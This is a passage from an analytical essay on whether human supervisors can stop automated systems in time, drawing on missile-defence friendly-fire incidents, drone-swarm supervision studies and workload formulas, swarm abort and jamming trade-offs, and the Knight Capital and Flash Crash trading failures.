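Military officials reply that fast or massed attacks leave no alternative to automation. In 2019 Vice Admiral Jon Hill, director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said that at today's speeds there was "no other answer" than to use artificial intelligence. Hawley, though critical of Patriot, agrees that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who try to approve or closely supervise every shot. Failing to shoot can also be deadly. In 1991 a software timing error kept a Patriot from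 intercepting a missile that hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers.

Defenders of these systems can also point out that crews decide when to permit automatic fire. According to an old Navy course slide, FAS's *Battle Group Operations*, no weapon can fire from the three lowest alert settings until operators change the mode. This gives crews real control, and they often have hours to think before they use it.

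The mode switch only works if crews reserve automatic fire for the conditions that justify it. Directive 3000.09 exempts some supervised weapons from senior review for defence against saturation attacks, but nine missiles in 30 days was not a saturation attack. The F/A-18 case also shows that the person in charge can lose track of the mode. A designer who relies on the switch should check that everyone who can affect a launch sees the current setting, and that the crew can limit automatic fire to particular threats, directions and periods. According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all-or-nothing and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

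### Drones and missiles together

Attack drones are often slow, which gives a crew more time to respond. A drone flying at 100 miles per hour takes 72 seconds to cross Phalanx's two-mile range, enough for a person to look at the evidence. But if 30 arrive together, the crew has an average of only 2.4 seconds for each. Approving each shot might work against a lone drone but not a large group, so a crew may have to change modes during a single attack.

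In the best-documented recent mistake, people decided to fire. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two US Navy Super Hornets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One crew ejected before their jet was hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The ship had identified the jet it shot down as an anti-ship cruise missile from Yemen's Houthi movement, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

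This attack was also fairly small. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the carrier group had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, and more drones were reported in the air. But the Gettysburg's IFF was faulty, and the sailors on watch did not know. The data link that shares aircraft positions had also been failing, and the ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the launches so that a helicopter could land. Investigators still held the captain responsible, because other available information showed that the decision to shoot was wrong. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser.

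Attempts to halt the firing also failed. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute. The Navy later found that the IFF software problem also affected other ships, and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

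More friendly-fire incidents occurred in 2026, during the war with Iran. In March, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. Days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that most people suspected a Patriot battery, while anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 on 4 December, after Iranian forces had launched drones and missiles near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot survived, and the military is still investigating. These incidents show that misidentification remains a danger, but neither account establishes whether an automatic mode was in use, so they do not show whether automatic fire makes the danger worse.

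## Drone swarms: what one supervisor can and cannot stop

The commander of a drone swarm, like a crew defending against one, faces too many drones to judge individually. The commander therefore gives orders to groups, and software decides what each vehicle does.

### Giving orders to a group

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme to test swarms of small drones and ground robots in mock towns on US Army bases. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the system that one of the programme's two main teams built. The swarm commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town with the vehicles moving through it.

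The commander's orders were called tactics. To find out what was on the outside of a building, for example, the process went like this:

1. The commander pointed at the building and chose the "Surveil" tactic.
2. A program called the dispatcher picked nearby drones with the right cameras, facing forward for the walls and downward for the roof.
3. Each drone planned its own route and tried to find a way round anything that blocked it.
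4. Drones that ran low on battery swapped with others, and those that finished flew back to the launch area.

The commander could also name particular vehicles, but that took longer. Before a mission, the team could combine many tactics into a plan with several phases, and the commander started each phase by pressing a virtual red button. On one day of the final exercise, a plan with eight tactics launched a volley of vehicles within seconds. One commander complained that the interface had no real way to change such a plan once it was running, and that a single wrong signal could have "very negative consequences".

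The commander could point at a vehicle to see its current tactic, battery level and planned route. A panel listed the tactics in progress, where the commander could end any of them. These displays were enough for the commander to notice that a group was heading for the wrong building.

The commander did not have enough information to judge whether a drone had correctly recognised what it found. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and decided it was of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles kept dropping out of contact. Recognition was also much easier than it would be with real people and vehicles, because civilians, enemies and bombs were represented by printed markers similar to QR codes. A drone that read a marker looked up its number and responded accordingly. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that more recognition errors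 might increase the commander's workload.

### The fan-out formula

*Fan-out* is the number of vehicles that one person can look after. Researchers at Brigham Young University developed the usual formula in the early 2000s:

fan-out = time a vehicle can be left alone / time it needs from the operator + 1

If a drone can work for 60 seconds before it needs help, and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 60/10 + 1 = 7. While the operator deals with one drone, the other six carry on by themselves. By the time the operator has spent 10 seconds on each of those six, the first one needs attention again.

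With seven drones, the operator is busy every second, and the schedule works only if the drones need help strictly in turn. If both times vary at random around the same averages (exponentially, as in the simplest queue models), a drone that needs help waits about 16 seconds before the operator gets to it. A drone that carries on may have made its mistake by then. Mary Cummings and colleagues later added waiting time to the formula, which lowers the estimate of how many drones one operator can handle.

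A bigger problem for anyone designing a veto is that fan-out depends on how long each drone can work without a person. If better software lets each drone work alone for ten minutes, the fan-out rises from 7 to 61 because the operator checks each drone less often. A drone that makes one decision a minute then makes ten decisions before anyone looks at it.

The formula also fits swarms badly because it assumes that every extra vehicle needs its own share of attention. An order to a group may take ten seconds whether the group has five drones or fifty. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that a single maximum for all swarms is impractical because the limit depends heavily on the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour. A manufacturer that advertises one operator for 100 drones should therefore have to explain what the operator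 does for each of them.

### A hundred robots in a mock town

Adams and colleagues answer "Yes!" to the question in their title. Their evidence comes from the last OFFSET exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Two commanders, usually working alone, wore sensors during twelve shifts. Every five seconds, software estimated their workload from 0 to 100, using their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

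Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range. The paper gives 3.2%, apparently from dividing by the number of normal estimates instead of all estimates. Yet the abstract says that the commanders' workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently".

Both descriptions are defensible, since overload was rare on average but came in clusters. The estimates reached the threshold in eight of the twelve shifts. On 16 November, when the team was showing the swarm to important visitors and trying to keep as many vehicles as possible active, 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes were in the overload range. The longest unbroken spell came the next day and lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds. These periods are more relevant than the average to whether a veto would work, because a busy commander has more actions to check and less time for each. The average also includes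 quiet periods and four shifts when rain confined the team to simulated vehicles in a hotel conference room.

The figure of 100 robots also needs qualifying, because on the main days the team had between 81 and 93 real vehicles, plus simulated ones. The drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. During the visitors' 35 minutes, the commander launched 74 different real vehicles, many of them more than once, but not all at the same time. While one person commanded the swarm, others swapped batteries and watched for danger on the ground.

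The workload estimates are uncertain. Both commanders were experts who had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017, so their results don't show what an ordinary soldier could do. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers took the visual part of the workload from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. Stress probably inflated some of the other estimates. The commanders rated their own workload at 33 out of 100 on average, while the software estimated about 47.

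The commanders' comments after the exercise are more useful for thinking about a veto. One felt "red lined" when they couldn't trust the software to choose vehicles and had to pick them by hand. In one session, the software could assign both real and simulated drones, but the commander had to select only simulated ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger people near the launch area. Both commanders said that choosing individual vehicles increased their workload, and one found it error-prone and said it left no attention for anything else.

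A commander who vetoes individual actions has to work in much the same way, vehicle by vehicle. OFFSET is good evidence that an expert can direct a large group through software, but it also suggests that the workload stays manageable only if the expert doesn't have to check what each vehicle is doing.

### Delivery drones over Dallas

Wing, a drone delivery company owned by Alphabet, uses drones that make deliveries without a pilot steering them. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues tested six of the company's pilots in a simulator for *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024). Each pilot supervised about 25 to 30 drones in flight for an hour, then supervised a larger fleet for another hour later that day. The researchers aimed for 80 to 100 drones in the second session, but the average was 76 because an unexplained fault kept the number near 62 in the second week.

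The pilots' estimated workload was about 29 out of 100 in both sessions, far below the overload threshold of 60. The number of drones made no significant difference to workload during routine flying. In one task, where two crewed aircraft appeared in the area, workload rose with the number of drones, but only very slightly. The report concludes that these results "debunk" the theory that more drones make a pilot perform worse.

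That is too strong a conclusion from six people. Every pilot also did the session with more drones second, after an hour of practice, which may have hidden some of the added difficulty. But the basic result is plausible for this job, because the pilots mainly watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather, which don't become harder to spot when more drones are in the air. They didn't steer the drones or approve deliveries.

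Wing's pilots have two main controls. They can pause the system, which prevents new departures but lets drones already in the air finish their deliveries, or they can order drones to land immediately. The study omitted the landing command because pilots rarely use it, so pilots in the test could not stop a flight in progress.

Only one event required the pilots to act. About 52 minutes into each session, the weather report changed and they were supposed to pause operations. In the first session, the change was a few characters in a line of coded text, which now gave a wind speed of 22 knots instead of 12. Most of the pilots knew roughly when to expect an update, but four of the six still hadn't paused more than two minutes after the change, and three apparently still hadn't after more than five. The pilots did much better in the second session, presumably because they now knew what to look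 for.

The slow responses came in the sessions with fewer drones, which supports the researchers' view that the number of drones is not the main limit on a pilot. The slow responses also show that a pilot can have a comfortable workload, answer more than 90% of questions about the situation correctly, and still miss the one change that calls for a stop.

### The vanishing drone

Hunt and colleagues tested a task closer to watching individual vehicles. Their 34 participants, recruited online, saw seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, in four colours, flying across a map. Two to four seconds into each clip, one drone disappeared. At the end, the participants reported its colour and rated their workload.

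The researchers also examined how changes in swarm size affected accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed when a clip had two or four more drones than the one before. When it had eight more, participants were less accurate than when both clips had the same number, and when it had eight fewer, they were more accurate. Larger changes had similar effects. One participant said that going from a few drones to many "increased my stress and decreased performance".

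The finding matters for swarms that receive reinforcements or merge with other groups during a mission. A supervisor may perform worst just after the new drones arrive, when there is also more to check. Adding drones a few at a time may help, although the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts. The participants were not trained operators and had no other tasks.

Hunt and colleagues say the task was not meant to resemble a real drone failure, which software could often detect by itself. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle is much harder to spot than one that vanishes, because it may fly exactly like a drone that attacks the right one.

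### What none of the three studies measured

None of these studies tested whether a person could stop one wrong action in time. OFFSET and the Wing study mainly measured workload, and Hunt and colleagues asked for an answer only after the clip had ended. To test this, researchers would have to plant a wrong action among many correct ones, let the supervisor cancel actions, and record how often the supervisor cancels the wrong one before it takes effect and how many correct ones they cancel by mistake.

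Low workload is poor evidence that a veto works, because a supervisor who has given up checking also has a low workload.

Without such an experiment, the load formula gives an upper limit on the share of decisions a supervisor can judge. Suppose 200 drones each make one decision a minute, and the supervisor needs five seconds to judge each one. The supervisor can then judge 12 of the 200 decisions each minute, or 6%, and the rest go ahead unexamined. If each judgement takes 12 seconds, about as long as NASA's pilots took to respond to a single collision alert, the share falls to 2.5%. Judging every decision at five seconds each would take 17 people working without pause.

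Nobody has to approve a drone's detour around a tree, but one supervisor could still be too slow to veto most attacks even if they reviewed nothing else. If each of the 200 drones attacks once in a 20-minute flight, the supervisor faces ten decisions a minute, which one person could just about judge without a break. But if the attacks come at random and the veto window is ten seconds, the queue formula gives only a 28% chance of finishing a judgement in time. Attacks are also unlikely to be spread evenly, since swarms are often meant to strike all at once. If all 200 drones attack within the same minute, the supervisor can again examine only 6% of the attacks.

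Supervision looks much more feasible when the supervisor judges orders to groups rather than to individual drones. Say the 200 drones are in ten groups, each group gets a new task every five minutes, and the supervisor needs ten seconds to judge a task. The supervisor is then busy a third of the time. If the drones need a minute to fly to where the task starts, that minute is the veto window, and the supervisor finishes about 98% of judgements within it. One person can therefore plausibly stop a group from going to the wrong place. The calculation does not show that the supervisor could stop one drone in the group from choosing the wrong target after it arrives.

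### Ways to stop a swarm

Once something has gone wrong, a supervisor can try to stop the drones in several ways:

| Method | What happens | What it depends on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Drones fly back to the launch area | A radio link, enough battery and a clear route | Many returning drones can get in each other's way |
| Hold or land | Drones stop where they are or come down | A radio link and safe ground below | Hovering drains the battery; a landed drone may fall into enemy hands |
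| Ending one group's task | Only the drones on that task stop | A radio link, and groups that match the fault | A fault shared by all groups continues in the others |
| Abort code | An attack drone breaks off, disarms or destroys itself | A radio link until the last moments of the attack | Useless once it is too late to turn away |
| Lost-link rule | A drone that loses contact follows a preset instruction | The drone noticing that it has lost contact | An enemy can trigger it by jamming |
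| Geographic or time limit | A drone does not act outside a set area or period | An accurate position and clock | Does not prevent mistakes inside the limits |

Some attack drones already have an abort function. AeroVironment, an American manufacturer, advertises a "wave-off" for its Switchblade, which lets the operator call off an attack after the drone has started its approach. An abort command needs protection against forgery, or an enemy could send it. In a swarm, it also has to reach every drone. If 3% of 200 drones don't receive it, six will continue the attack. The supervisor's screen should therefore show which drones have confirmed the order, not just that the order went out.

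Recall is the least destructive way to stop reusable drones, but it can be slow. The OFFSET team launched a mission in strong wind at 13:31 on 17 November 2021, and some of its older drones began to fall out of the sky almost immediately. The commander's display was not receiving data from the vehicles, and he or she could not issue orders until the connection was restored. Colleagues were asking for a recall, but the commander only began to send it at 13:37.

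Other people had already noticed the fault and decided what to do about it, so the commander didn't have to. Six minutes still passed, almost entirely because the stop itself didn't work. A swarm of 200 drones that each make one decision a minute would have made 1,200 decisions in that time. Even if a recall arrived 30 seconds after the first sign of a fault, the swarm would already have made 100 decisions.

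Ending one group's task is often a good compromise. It takes a single command, as a recall does, but the rest of the swarm can carry on, so a supervisor has less reason to hesitate. This works best if drones are grouped by the faults they are likely to share. In the OFFSET case, a single command for every drone of the older model would have been more useful than one for every drone near a particular building.

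### When jamming removes the veto

A supervisor who loses the radio link can neither see what the drones are doing nor order them to stop. In OFFSET this happened without any enemy interference. The mobile network only worked when a vehicle had a clear line to the base station, and robots inside buildings were out of contact. At one point the data arrived at least half a minute late, which one commander described as "flying blind". With a 30-second delay, a drone flying at 10 metres per second can be 300 metres from where the screen shows it.

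The designer has to decide in advance what a drone does when it loses contact. If it returns, lands or holds its position, losing the link cannot lead to an unwanted attack, but an enemy can stop the whole swarm by jamming it. If it continues with its mission, jamming no longer protects the enemy, but nobody can call the drone back. A military that buys autonomy to overcome jamming will want the drone to continue.

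Under an intermediate rule, a drone that loses its link could keep flying and observing but attack only after contact returns, or it could attack only targets that a person had already approved. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 took the second approach. It barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting and engaging targets after losing contact unless an operator had already selected those targets. The rule did not cover fully autonomous weapons, and prior approval can be out of date by the time the drone arrives.

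Another option is a continuous permission signal. The control station sends a short message every second, for instance, and a drone that misses five in a row breaks off. A drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel about 100 metres between losing the link and breaking off. This guarantees that the drone either remains under control or stops soon after losing contact, but it doesn't give the supervisor more time to judge an attack. It also makes the swarm easy to jam, so armed forces may accept it for training and operations near civilians but reject it at the front.

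Both sides in Ukraine have protected single drones from radio jamming by controlling them through a thin fibre-optic cable. This would be hard to do for a large swarm, because each drone has to carry its own cable and the cables could tangle.

Geographic limits keep working without a radio link, so they are the obvious backup when a supervisor loses contact with a drone. They restrict where it can do damage, but only if it can determine its position accurately, and an enemy that jams radio links may also jam or fake satellite navigation signals.

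### What armed forces were using by late 2026

News reports use "swarm" loosely, sometimes to mean only that many drones attacked at once. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 used 117 drones and a corresponding number of operators. This was a mass attack, but no single person supervised a group of drones.

Ukraine has also used drones that do coordinate with each other. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian forces were regularly attacking with software from a local company called Swarmer. A typical group had three drones, and the largest had about eight. People chose the target, and the drones coordinated their flight and decided among themselves when each should strike. One officer said that his unit had used the software more than a hundred times. These groups are far smaller than the swarms of 100 or more drones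 in demonstrations, and small enough that a person might follow each drone.

A different kind of autonomy is more common on single attack drones. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and software steers the drone through the last stretch even if jamming cuts the link. Once the link is gone, the pilot can't correct a bad choice. In July 2025 Auterion, a drone software company, announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 kits for this under a Pentagon contract. Drone technology in Ukraine changes within months, so these reports from 2025 describe the minimum in use by late 2026.

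The main US effort in 2026 was software that lets one person command many kinds of vehicle. On 13 January, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced a competition with up to $100 million in awards (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). Entrants had to build software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch commands into instructions for machines. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, wanted commanders to be able to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language.

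Donovan also said that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why, and in the same statement called for more speed to overwhelm adversaries. Plain-language orders could help the human understand the system if the software shows how it has interpreted an order before it launches anything. The commander could then reject a misunderstanding while there is still time to think. Without that step, the commander may not notice a misunderstanding until two hundred drones are flying in the wrong direction.

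*Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced on 19 November that it had advanced the programme. A Navy SEAL involved in the work said that it "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations" and would reduce workload. The Pentagon said it would publish the results of the competition once it was complete. The announcement is evidence that the programme is in development, but not that a swarm has been used in combat. The article covers assigning tasks to vehicles, managing them and understanding them, but not how the operator would abort an attack or what the vehicles would do without a communications link.

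The organisation that might use such software was also new. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth unveiled an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, an internal memo was still setting deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

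Some developers want software to do the checking that a supervisor cannot. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the American company MSBAI that has coordinated teams of 200 aircraft, though only in simulation. Learned models propose actions, and separate fixed rules can refuse any that break a hard limit. People set the limits, approve consequential actions and can override the system. A rule can check 200 aircraft as quickly as one, but it can only enforce limits that somebody has written down. If many of the aircraft need approval at once, the person approving them faces the same queue as any other supervisor. The paper presents its work on fluid dynamics and space operations, rather than on aircraft, as its strongest evidence.

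European developers have made similar claims. In January 2025 Sweden's armed forces and the manufacturer Saab presented software that would let soldiers control up to 100 drones at once, and planned to try it in an Arctic exercise that March. When the German company Helsing launched its HX-2 attack drone in December 2024, it said a single operator could control a swarm of them. These claims are about how many drones a person can direct, so a buyer who also wants a usable veto should ask to see someone stop a single wrong attack during a full-sized demonstration, first with the link working and then with it jammed.

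## Trading failures that people watched but did not stop

The drone studies do not settle whether a supervisor can stop a real fault in time. Automated trading offers better evidence, because exchanges record the time of every trade and regulators investigate the worst failures. In 2012, staff at the broker Knight Capital had 45 minutes to stop a faulty program. In the Flash Crash of 2010, a large automated sale ran for 13 minutes before an exchange's computers paused trading. Thousands of smaller price jumps each lasted less than a second and a half.

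### The eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. When a customer wanted to buy 10,000 shares, say, a Knight program called SMARS sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought all 10,000. On 1 August 2012, one of the computers running SMARS kept buying and selling after it had filled the customers' orders.

The US stock market regulator reconstructed what happened in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The fault took nine years to develop:

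1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted how many shares an order had already bought or sold. Without that count, Power Peg could no longer tell when an order was complete. Nobody retested it.
3. In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on.
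4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.
5. On 1 August seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's SMARS system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others, and would have to buy them back. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for over half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

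Nobody could have vetoed these trades one by one. They averaged about 1,500 per second, so about 7,400 would have gone through while a supervisor spent five seconds reviewing one. Even with unlimited time, a supervisor might have approved most of them, because customers had asked to trade those stocks and only the total amount traded was wrong.

Knight's automatic check on prices had the same weakness. It kept orders within 9.5% of the best price on the market, but it did not count how many orders SMARS was sending. It also didn't apply to these 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened. The SEC suggested comparing the orders that left SMARS with the orders that entered it. Even a crude version of that check would have caught the fault, since 212 orders went in and millions came out. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the customers' orders were complete, but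 it did not pass this on to SMARS.

### Ninety-seven e-mails

The first warning came at 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30. Some customers had sent orders for early trading, and these caused an internal system to e-mail a group of Knight's staff about an error in SMARS. The internal system sent 97 e-mails before the opening, about one every 55 seconds. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them afterwards to find the fault.

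Knight's failure to act on the e-mails looks worse in hindsight than it probably did that morning. Knight had not designed them as alerts or made anyone responsible for responding to them, and staff generally did not read them. The e-mails described the error as "Power Peg disabled", which named a feature Knight had abandoned nine years earlier and might even have sounded reassuring.

When the market opened, senior staff noticed something was wrong because large positions were building up in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily kept trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly work out where the new ones came from.

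Their main monitoring tool, PMON, did little to help. It showed positions only after the trades had gone through, and it raised no alarms. The 33 Account had a $2 million limit, but PMON did not display limits, so anyone looking at the screen had to know the figure already. When trading was heavy, PMON also fell behind and gave inaccurate reports. A test on a normal day would not have revealed this, which is a good reason to test a supervisor's display with as many events per second as a serious fault would produce.

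### Looking for the cause while the program ran

Knight's technology team tried to find the fault while SMARS remained connected to the market. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a common and often effective response when software fails just after an update. But the previous version contained Power Peg, so new orders with the flag now triggered it on all eight servers instead of one. If the flagged orders were spread evenly among the servers, the change could have made the fault up to eight times as bad for later orders.

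The team could have disconnected SMARS and looked for the cause afterwards. They only needed to know that an account with a $2 million limit held many times that amount to see that SMARS should stop. Explaining the fault was harder, because they would have had to connect a feature retired in 2003, a change to the code in 2005 and a server missed in July.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident and had not told its technology staff "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market". SMARS carried at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, and most of its servers were working properly at first, so an engineer who disconnected it on a suspicion would have interrupted customers' legitimate orders and might have had to justify that later. A written threshold would have removed that worry, although the SEC did not find that anyone at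 Knight held back because of it.

Knight's senior staff saw the positions growing from the start, but they had no quick way to tell where the positions came from and no rule that allowed somebody to stop SMARS before finding out. Slow reflexes do not explain the 45-minute delay, since people in the laboratory experiments usually needed less than a minute for even the harder judgements.

### What an earlier stop would have saved

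Knight's unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it owned and the shares it owed. Over 45 minutes, that is an average of about $2.5 million per second. At that rate, SMARS would have reached the $2 million limit on the 33 Account, which Knight's computers did not enforce, in about one second.

The loss averaged about $170,000 per second. Multiplying this by the time to stop gives a rough idea of what Knight would have lost if it had stopped sooner:

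| SMARS stops after | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | $150 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| 15 minutes | $2.2 billion | $153 million |
| 45 minutes (actual) | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The table probably overstates the losses from an early stop. The positions likely grew more slowly while only one server was faulty, and a small position is usually cheaper to sell than a huge one because selling it moves the price less. If the positions had at first grown at a tenth of the average speed, SMARS would have taken eight seconds to reach the limit.

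An automatic limit would have protected Knight far better, but a person could still have prevented most of the damage. On these figures, disconnecting SMARS after five minutes would have saved about $400 million. Disconnecting it after one minute would have limited the loss to about $10 million, not much more than Knight had lost in an unrelated mistake the year before.

Strictly enforcing the $2 million limit might have stopped legitimate trading, because the 33 Account held leftover positions from several parts of the business and a busy but normal day might have pushed it over the limit. Knight would have had to find out how often that happened and perhaps raise the limit. But SMARS would have reached even a $50 million limit in about 20 seconds.

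One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed preset limits on profit and loss. But the software that sent Knight's orders was not connected to any limit on the firm's total exposure.

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million through an earlier mistake in October 2011. It ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery plans, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using the test data to quote prices. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not check whether its other systems could also send bad orders. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow. According to SEC (2013), Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the agency's first case under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to the market.

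### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's staff could see that one program was out of control, but the trouble in the Flash Crash came largely from programs that were working as intended. The Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell about 900 points in less than five minutes and recovered most of the loss in the next 15.

Staff of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, in September 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. According to the report, the market was already nervous that day when a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 *E-mini* contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company's program set the selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading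 volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went.

Under a rule like this, the program's own sales can lead it to sell faster. If other traders buy the contracts and quickly resell them to one another, trading volume rises even though few of them want to keep what they bought. The program increases its sales from 900 contracts a minute to 2,700 when volume rises from 10,000 a minute to 30,000. The regulators found that high-frequency traders had passed contracts around in much this way, and compared this to a game of hot potato.

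By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buyers' outstanding orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds.

The safeguard deals with *stop orders*, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level. One sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. The exchange's computers paused trading when a chain of these orders would have moved the price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not carry out any. The exchange then reopened trading with an auction, as at the start of a trading day. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the price stabilised and soon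 began to rise, even though the mutual fund's program kept selling until 2:51.

The five-second pause probably helped by breaking the chain of automatic sales and giving buyers and their programs time to place new orders, since it was too short for people to work out why the market was falling. A single case can't prove that the price would have kept falling without the pause. The pause covered only the E-mini. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities took place at prices at least 60% away from where they had been at 2:40.

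Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before it. They found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. These firms and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Someone supervising one of the high-frequency firms might have seen its software behaving much as it had all week, and would have had no obvious reason to stop it.

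The mutual fund company had the best chance to intervene, since its program ran for 19 minutes. But the program was working as instructed, so to see a reason to stop it, the staff watching it would have had to suspect that their own sale was moving the whole market. The company could have avoided the problem much more easily beforehand by setting the program to stop selling if the price fell too far.

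Some analysts dispute how much this one sale mattered. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program only placed offers and waited for buyers to take them, so it did not push the price down. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later study which found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at whatever price is available. Nanex also pointed out that most of the program's sales came after the price had hit bottom. That fits the regulators' figures, which show 40,000 contracts still to be sold at 2:45, but the 35,000 already sold were a very large amount.

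### Price jumps shorter than 1.5 seconds

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, looked for much shorter events in US share prices from 2006 to 2011. They counted a jump when a stock's price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% in total, all within less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such jumps, or roughly a dozen per trading day across the market. Two of their examples lasted 25 milliseconds.

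Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, studied 5,140 mini flash crashes from four especially turbulent months and found that they lasted 413 milliseconds on average. Volunteers who pressed a button at an expected flash of light took 231 milliseconds, so an average crash would be more than half over before a trader could react. The trader would also need time to decide whether the price was wrong.

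The researchers disagree about what causes the jumps. This matters for supervision because people can only act before such events, and the right preventive measure may depend on the cause.

### Crowded algorithms

Johnson and colleagues think the jumps show a market that machines have taken over. In their data, the sizes of jumps that lasted longer than a second fitted a *power law*, in which each doubling of the size makes a jump rarer by the same factor. Larger and slower price movements follow this pattern too. When the researchers included jumps shorter than about 650 milliseconds for falls and 950 for rises, the sizes no longer fitted it.

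They point out that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that her king is in checkmate. Below roughly that duration, they argue, people can no longer influence prices and the market enters an "all-machine phase". They suggest the threshold is lower for falls because most traders own shares and react to a fall as fast as they can.

Their model gives a reason why machines alone would cause more jumps. It has N traders who all watch the last m price movements and choose among 2^(m+1) strategies. Very fast programs have to be simple, so they use a short history. With m = 3 there are only 16 strategies, so 100 traders would average about six per strategy, and many of them would buy or sell at the same moment. With m = 9 there are 1,024 strategies, and most traders would be the only one using their strategy. Price swings grow in proportion to N when strategies are crowded,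 but roughly with the square root of N when they are not, so quadrupling the number of traders would quadruple the swings in the first case and roughly double them in the second.

The model fits the data, but the data do not show who was trading. A person can also start a very fast jump by entering one order that is far too large, because the exchange's computers may match it with dozens of waiting orders in 25 milliseconds. Johnson and colleagues invited other explanations and said that choosing between them might require knowing who made the trades. They published a later version of the work as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013).

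### Sweep orders and market rules

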